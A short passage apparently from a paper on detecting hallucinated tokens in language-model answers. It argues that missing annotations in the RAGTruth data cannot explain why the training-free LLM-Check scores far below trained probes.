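The token-level gap between training-free detectors and probes on RAGTruth's answers is too large to be explained by missing labels. In *CORTEX*, the training-free LLM-Check had an AUROC of at most 0.65, while most probes reached 0.88 to 0.94. Annotators marked about 5.4% of the tokens as errors. If they missed the same number, unmarked errors would make up about 6% of the tokens counted as clean. Even if LLM-Check scored all of these above every marked error, removing them would raise its AUROC only to 0.69 (0.65/0.94). If annotators had missed four times as many tokens as they marked, the limit would be 0.84, still below those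 probes' scores.
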